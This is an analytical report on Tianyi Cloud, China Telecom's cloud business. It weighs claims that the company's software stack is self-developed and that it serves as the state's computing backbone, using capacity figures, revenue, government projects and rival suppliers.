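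In the December 2024 benchmark on CentOS, TeleDB ran analytical queries on 10 terabytes of data, using 22 servers with Intel Xeon processors. An independent auditor checked the test. The result is good evidence that TeleDB works at that size, but not that it performs as well on CTyunOS and Chinese processors. Tianyi Cloud (2024) says it has adapted TeleDB to the main Chinese chips and operating systems, which is a claim about compatibility, not speed.

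### One cloud, many chips

"One cloud, many chips" means that one platform manages servers with different processors. Most servers use x86 chips, which Intel and AMD make. Phytium and Kunpeng processors use the ARM instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can execute), which originated in Britain. China also has its own instruction sets, including LoongArch. For AI, the platform also has to manage accelerators from several Chinese makers.

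US export controls are a large part of the reason. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI accelerators to China since 2022, and it had already put Huawei, Hygon and Phytium on its trade blacklist, which limits their access to American technology. A cloud that depends on one supplier, foreign or Chinese, could become unable to expand. The government wants the same flexibility. Its 2023 purchasing standard, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）*, calls for desktop operating systems that support five processor families from a common source. According to the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报*, a spokesman for the planning ministry said in May 2026 that the ministry was guiding the adaptation of Chinese AI models to Chinese chips.

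Tianyi Cloud inherited part of this flexibility from openEuler, which already supports ARM, x86, LoongArch and three other processor families. Tianyi Cloud's engineers still have to test each combination of processor family, operating-system release and database version. Five families, three releases and two versions make 30 combinations, and each additional family adds six.

Mixed chips also waste capacity. To keep room for a sudden job that needs 100 servers, a cloud with one kind of processor needs 100 idle machines. If it has four kinds and each customer's programs run on only one of them, it needs 400 to give every customer the same guarantee.

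The most ambitious hardware claim is in a World Internet Conference prize citation, which credits Tianyi Cloud with China's first server "fully localized at the component level". The citation gives no model number, parts list or definition of "localized", so it is unclear whether Chinese companies designed the parts, assembled them or manufactured them from start to finish.

A Phytium processor would support only part of the claim. Chen's *国产CPU首次在5G扩皮基站实现规模化应用* calls a related Phytium chip domestic but notes that it uses the ARM instruction set. A server also needs memory, storage, network chips, power components and firmware (the software built into its hardware). The claim may be true in some sense, but a buyer worried about sanctions should treat it as unproven until there is a list showing who designed and made each part, and where.

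### Originality and control at each layer

Building on open source is normal for a cloud company. Amazon has its own version of Linux and a hypervisor based on KVM, and sells databases compatible with MySQL and PostgreSQL. Starting from scratch would take Tianyi Cloud years and cut it off from other developers' fixes. But the term "self-developed" can mislead, because many readers will take it to mean written from scratch, especially in an annual report that does not mention openEuler alongside it.

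The evidence that Tianyi Cloud controls CTyunOS is stronger than the evidence that CTyunOS is original. The company can build, change and repair the system, but it started with a complete operating system and still benefits from the work of a large community.

The distributed version of TeleDB has the best claim to originality, because dividing a database among many machines is difficult and Tianyi Cloud has described specific mechanisms for doing it. Versions that package MySQL or openGauss with modest changes would have a much weaker claim.

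The case that TeleCloudOS is self-developed is less certain. Managing tens of thousands of servers probably required a great deal of new code, and the company clearly can adapt the platform to new processors. But the platform derives from OpenStack and uses KVM, so a claim that the company wrote all of it is implausible. A component list for version 5.0 would help show how much is new.

"Self-developed" is mostly the wrong term for the bottom of the stack. Phytium and Huawei supply the Chinese processors in the published tests, so Tianyi Cloud's contribution is making its software work on them.

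## How to test the claim to be the state's computing backbone

China Telecom calls Tianyi Cloud China's "national cloud", and in December 2024 Tianyi Cloud described itself as the "national team" for cloud services. Calling it the state's general-purpose computing backbone is a stronger claim, because neither phrase refers to general-purpose computing or to how much of the state's work runs on it. The stronger claim would need evidence that the government gave Tianyi Cloud this role, that it has the capacity, that the state depends on it, and that other suppliers could not easily take over.

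### Who calls it the national cloud

In its annual report for 2023, China Telecom wrote that the framework of Tianyi Cloud as a national cloud had fully taken shape. In April 2025 its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, was still promising to build Tianyi Cloud into the national cloud. The company declared the work complete in its Chinese annual report for 2025, *中国电信股份有限公司 2025 年年度报告*. In the corresponding passage of its English results, it wrote only that it had "completed the construction of China Telecom Cloud", omitting the claim about a national cloud.

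None of these statements cites a government decision giving Tianyi Cloud the role or explains what a cloud must do to count as national. The label is also partly a brand, since Ma reported the official English name as "State Cloud". A deputy head of the National Data Administration attended the conference where Ke spoke, which suggests official goodwill but is not an appointment.

The evidence of an official role is better in research. China Telecom leads a cloud computing "original technology source base" and an innovation consortium. China Telecom says both received a Grade A in 2026 from the commission that supervises the central state enterprises. It also leads construction of a shared computing pool for those enterprises. None of these roles obliges a ministry or a city to run its systems on Tianyi Cloud. A government document that named Tianyi Cloud as a required or preferred supplier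 would be stronger evidence of a mandate.

### How much general-purpose capacity it has

The last total for general-purpose computing in China Telecom's annual results was 4.1 EFLOPS, for the end of 2023. Later results give totals only for intelligent computing. The table shows the published capacity in EFLOPS, with the 2022 figures calculated from the growth reported for 2023.

| Date | General-purpose | Own intelligent | Own and accessed intelligent |
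|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2.1 for both types together | – | – |
| End of 2022 | 3.1 | 2.9 | – |
| End of 2023 | 4.1 | 11.0 | – |
| End of 2024 | – | 35 | 62 |
| End of 2025 | – | 46 | 91 |
| June 2026 | – | 70.8 | over 118.8 |

In March 2022, China Telecom planned to reach 3.8 EFLOPS by the end of that year. The two figures for 2022 total 6.0 EFLOPS, which does not show that the company beat its target by more than half, because the figures are measured at different precisions. According to a note in the 2023 report, China Telecom counts general-purpose computing at FP32, which stores each number in 32 bits, and intelligent computing at FP16, which uses 16.

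Nvidia's A100, a widely used accelerator, has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second at FP16, 16 times its peak of 19.5 trillion at FP32. If China Telecom's 11.0 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in 2023 had come entirely from A100s, it would have been about 0.7 EFLOPS at FP32. That is a sixth of the general-purpose total of 4.1 EFLOPS, whereas the published figure is more than two and a half times that total. The ratio for China Telecom's actual mix of chips is probably different, but the sum of 4.1 and 11.0 would still be meaningless.

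EFLOPS are also a poor measure of general-purpose computing, because a database, for example, mostly looks up records and moves data and does little arithmetic with decimals. The number of servers would be more useful, and the 2022 plan allows a rough estimate. China Telecom budgeted RMB 14 billion for 160,000 cloud servers and expected its capacity to rise by 1.7 EFLOPS. That is nearly 11 trillion operations per second for each server, which is plausible for a machine with two processors. At the same rate, 4.1 EFLOPS would be a little under 400,000 servers. This is a big cloud, though the estimate assumes that few of the new servers were for AI and that few old ones were retired.

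National figures are harder to use. According to Digital China Summit (2025), the industry ministry put the country's intelligent computing at 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, or 35 per cent of all computing power. If both figures use the same precision, everything else comes to about 1,390 EFLOPS, and China Telecom's 4.1 EFLOPS is 0.3 per cent of that. But the ministry may have calculated the percentage at FP32 and the 748 EFLOPS at FP16. In that case, if the A100's FP16-to-FP32 ratio of 16 applied to the whole country, the remainder would be only about 87 EFLOPS and China Telecom's share nearly 5 per cent.

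The share is small either way, even allowing for some growth after 2023. But the national total also includes machines that internet companies use for shopping, video and games. The share of the computing that government bodies use would be a fairer test and could be much higher, but China Telecom does not publish it in its results.

### The AI clusters and other people's machines

China Telecom's intelligent computing capacity grew more than sixfold between the end of 2023 and June 2026, from 11.0 to 70.8 EFLOPS. It added 24.8 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. The 35 EFLOPS that China Telecom owned at the end of 2024 was a little under 5 per cent of the 748 EFLOPS in the country a few months later, if the national figure is at FP16.

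The larger totals include machines that belong to partners. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* reports 62 EFLOPS, including capacity from 50 partners, and its sustainability report, *2024年可持续发展报告（ESG报告）*, gives the partners' share as 27 EFLOPS. By June 2026 that share was about 48 EFLOPS, or two-fifths of the total. Xirang can send work to these machines, but the published totals do not show how much of their time is free or whether their owners' jobs come first. Several platforms could also connect to the same machine, so adding up different operators' totals could count it more than once.

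The prize citation that gives Tianyi Cloud's AI layout as "2+3+7+X" does not list the places. The 2 probably stands for the two liquid-cooled clusters of 10,000 accelerators that China Telecom had built by the end of 2024, one in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei and one in the Yangtze River Delta. The Yangtze River Delta cluster, at Lingang in Shanghai, opened in March 2024 with Chinese-made chips. China Telecom also listed clusters of a thousand accelerators in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, but these five locations do not explain the 3 or the 7.

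By June 2026 there were four clusters of 10,000 accelerators each. If each accelerator were roughly as fast as an A100, the four clusters would provide about 12 EFLOPS, or a sixth of China Telecom's own capacity. Newer chips would raise that share. Even so, much of the capacity is probably in smaller pools, which can run trained AI models but are less suitable for training the largest ones.

China Telecom also reported that "the utilisation rate of intelligent computing reached 94%". It did not define the rate, which could be the share of accelerators that customers have reserved, the share running a job at a given moment, or an average over some period. It is almost certainly not the share of theoretical peak performance that goes into useful calculation, because the company's 2024 figure for that was 47 per cent, for training on 10,000 accelerators, and it called this a leading result for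 Chinese-made chips. The Chinese label for the 47 per cent figure also translates as "computing utilisation rate", so the two are easy to confuse.

Customers could have reserved 94 per cent of the accelerators and used them at 47 per cent efficiency, in which case about 44 per cent of peak computing capacity would be doing useful work. A high reservation rate would be good evidence of demand, but it would not show whether the customers were government offices, AI companies or other parts of China Telecom.

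These clusters are the fastest-growing part of the business, but they are weak evidence for a general-purpose backbone because a tax office cannot run its database on AI accelerators and a city's websites do not need them.

### What the state runs on it

In its annual report for 2024, China Telecom reported work on government digital projects in all 31 provinces, more than 250 cities and some 1,000 counties and districts. China has 333 prefecture-level areas, so this covers about three-quarters of them. The company had also built regional computing networks for 18 cities, including Beijing, Shenzhen, Suzhou and Tianjin.

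This reach is impressive, but "taking part" in a city's digital projects can mean anything from running its whole government cloud to supplying one application, as the cases in the sustainability report show. In Huizhou, Guangdong, China Telecom's branch built a single government cloud platform to replace separate departmental systems. If most departments have moved to it, the city depends on Tianyi Cloud for much of its daily work. In Shanghai, China Telecom supplied an AI model for the 12345 line, which residents call with questions and complaints. The company says the model cut the time to answer a question from two minutes to 20 seconds. That is useful, but the city could presumably run the line without the model, as it did before.

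The Anhui government cloud is probably closer to the Huizhou case, because a province would not normally seek an "enhanced" security pass for a system that did only minor work.

The state also includes the central state enterprises, among which China Telecom reported an "AI penetration rate" of 85 per cent for 2025. This presumably means that 85 per cent of the groups buy at least one AI product from China Telecom, which is only weak evidence of where they host their accounting and factory systems.

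Procurement records would be better evidence than any of these counts. An award notice normally gives the price and the supplier, and the tender documents can show how long the contract runs and whether several suppliers share the work. A five-year contract to host all of a province's departments would be much stronger evidence than ten contracts for separate applications.

### What the revenue includes

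| Year | Cloud revenue (RMB billion) | Capital spending (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27.9 | 86.7 |
| 2022 | 57.9 | 93.0 (planned) |
| 2023 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| 2024 | 113.9 | 93.5 |
| 2025 | 120.7 | 80.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 61.8 | 32.4 |

The 2022 cloud revenue is calculated from the 2023 growth rate. Revenue doubled in 2021 and again in 2022, but rose by only 6 per cent in 2025. The spending figures cover the whole company, including its mobile and broadband networks.

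China Telecom's results do not define cloud revenue, but the figure clearly includes more than server rental. In 2026 the company divided its main revenue into a Communications Business and an Intelligence Business, which includes "computing power, platforms, data, models, intelligent applications". The Intelligence Business brought in RMB 31.1 billion in the first half of the year, about half of the RMB 61.8 billion reported for the cloud, so at least RMB 30.7 billion of cloud revenue must have come from outside that business.

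The accounts for 2025 have a similar overlap. Cloud revenue and data-centre revenue add up to RMB 155.2 billion, more than the RMB 147.3 billion from all of Industrial Digitalisation, the segment for business and government customers. Either some revenue counts as both cloud and data centre, or some of the cloud revenue comes from other segments. Cloud storage for households and network lines sold together with cloud services could explain this. So the revenue shows that Tianyi Cloud is a big business, but not how much computing the state buys.

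Market research makes companies easier to compare because it applies the same definitions to all of them. The research firm IDC estimated that China Telecom had 9.0 per cent of the market for public cloud infrastructure and platforms in the third quarter of 2021. By the third quarter of 2025, it ranked second for infrastructure alone and in the top three when platforms such as databases were included. The company also claimed first place in infrastructure for government public clouds in 2023. This ranking is probably the most relevant to the backbone claim, although it excludes private clouds that government bodies run on their own premises.

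### Who could replace it

Alibaba has long led China's public cloud market. In February 2025 it announced plans to spend at least RMB 380 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about RMB 127 billion a year. China Telecom's total capital spending in 2025, including its mobile network, was RMB 80.4 billion. Alibaba could provide the computing, but it is a private company, and some government bodies may prefer a state-owned supplier for sensitive systems.

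China Mobile and China Unicom do not have that disadvantage, since both are state-owned and have national networks and local staff. China Mobile reported cloud revenue of RMB 100.4 billion for 2024 and China Unicom RMB 68.6 billion, compared with Tianyi Cloud's RMB 113.9 billion. The carriers may define cloud revenue differently, but these figures do not suggest that Tianyi Cloud lacks comparable rivals.

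The ministry's statistics on the three carriers are of limited use because they may not be comparable from year to year. China Telecom's annual reports give the ministry's combined total as more than 50 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024 and more than 94.4 EFLOPS a year later. China Telecom's own capacity would be at most 70 per cent of the first total and at most 49 per cent of the second. The other two carriers would then have tripled their capacity in a year, from about 15 to 48 EFLOPS. At least part of that rise probably comes from a change of definition, because the later figure covers capacity that the carriers can "dispatch", which may include partners' machines.

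Huawei competes with Tianyi Cloud by selling its own cloud, but it is also one of Tianyi Cloud's suppliers. Tianyi Cloud probably depends on Huawei more than Huawei depends on it.

How easily Tianyi Cloud could be replaced also depends on the time available. If it stopped taking new customers, a city planning a new system could choose among at least four other large suppliers. If its existing sites failed, cities with most of their systems there would be in serious trouble, because moving a government's databases and applications can take months or years. A move to China Mobile might require few changes to the programs, because both clouds use versions of openEuler, but a large customer would still have to copy its data, test every application and find enough spare servers in the right province.

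### The best case on each side

The best case for the claim starts with Tianyi Cloud's ownership by a central state enterprise, its sites in every province and its work with governments in most cities. The company says it was first in government public cloud, and officials gave its parent a leading role in cloud research and in the computing pool for state enterprises. A backbone doesn't have to handle all of the state's computing. If hundreds of cities run essential systems on Tianyi Cloud and could not move them quickly, the state depends on it, whether or not any document calls it the national cloud.

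Almost all of this would also be true, to some degree, of China Mobile and China Unicom, which counts against the claim. State ownership and national coverage make Tianyi Cloud one of several suitable suppliers, and a government that buys from all of them has no single backbone. The evidence is also weakest for the most specific parts of the claim. Its total for general-purpose computing is almost three years old and probably a small percentage of the national total, while the impressive recent growth is in AI accelerators, which do a different job. China Telecom publishes many counts of cities and projects, but its results omit the most important number, the share of government systems that run on its cloud.
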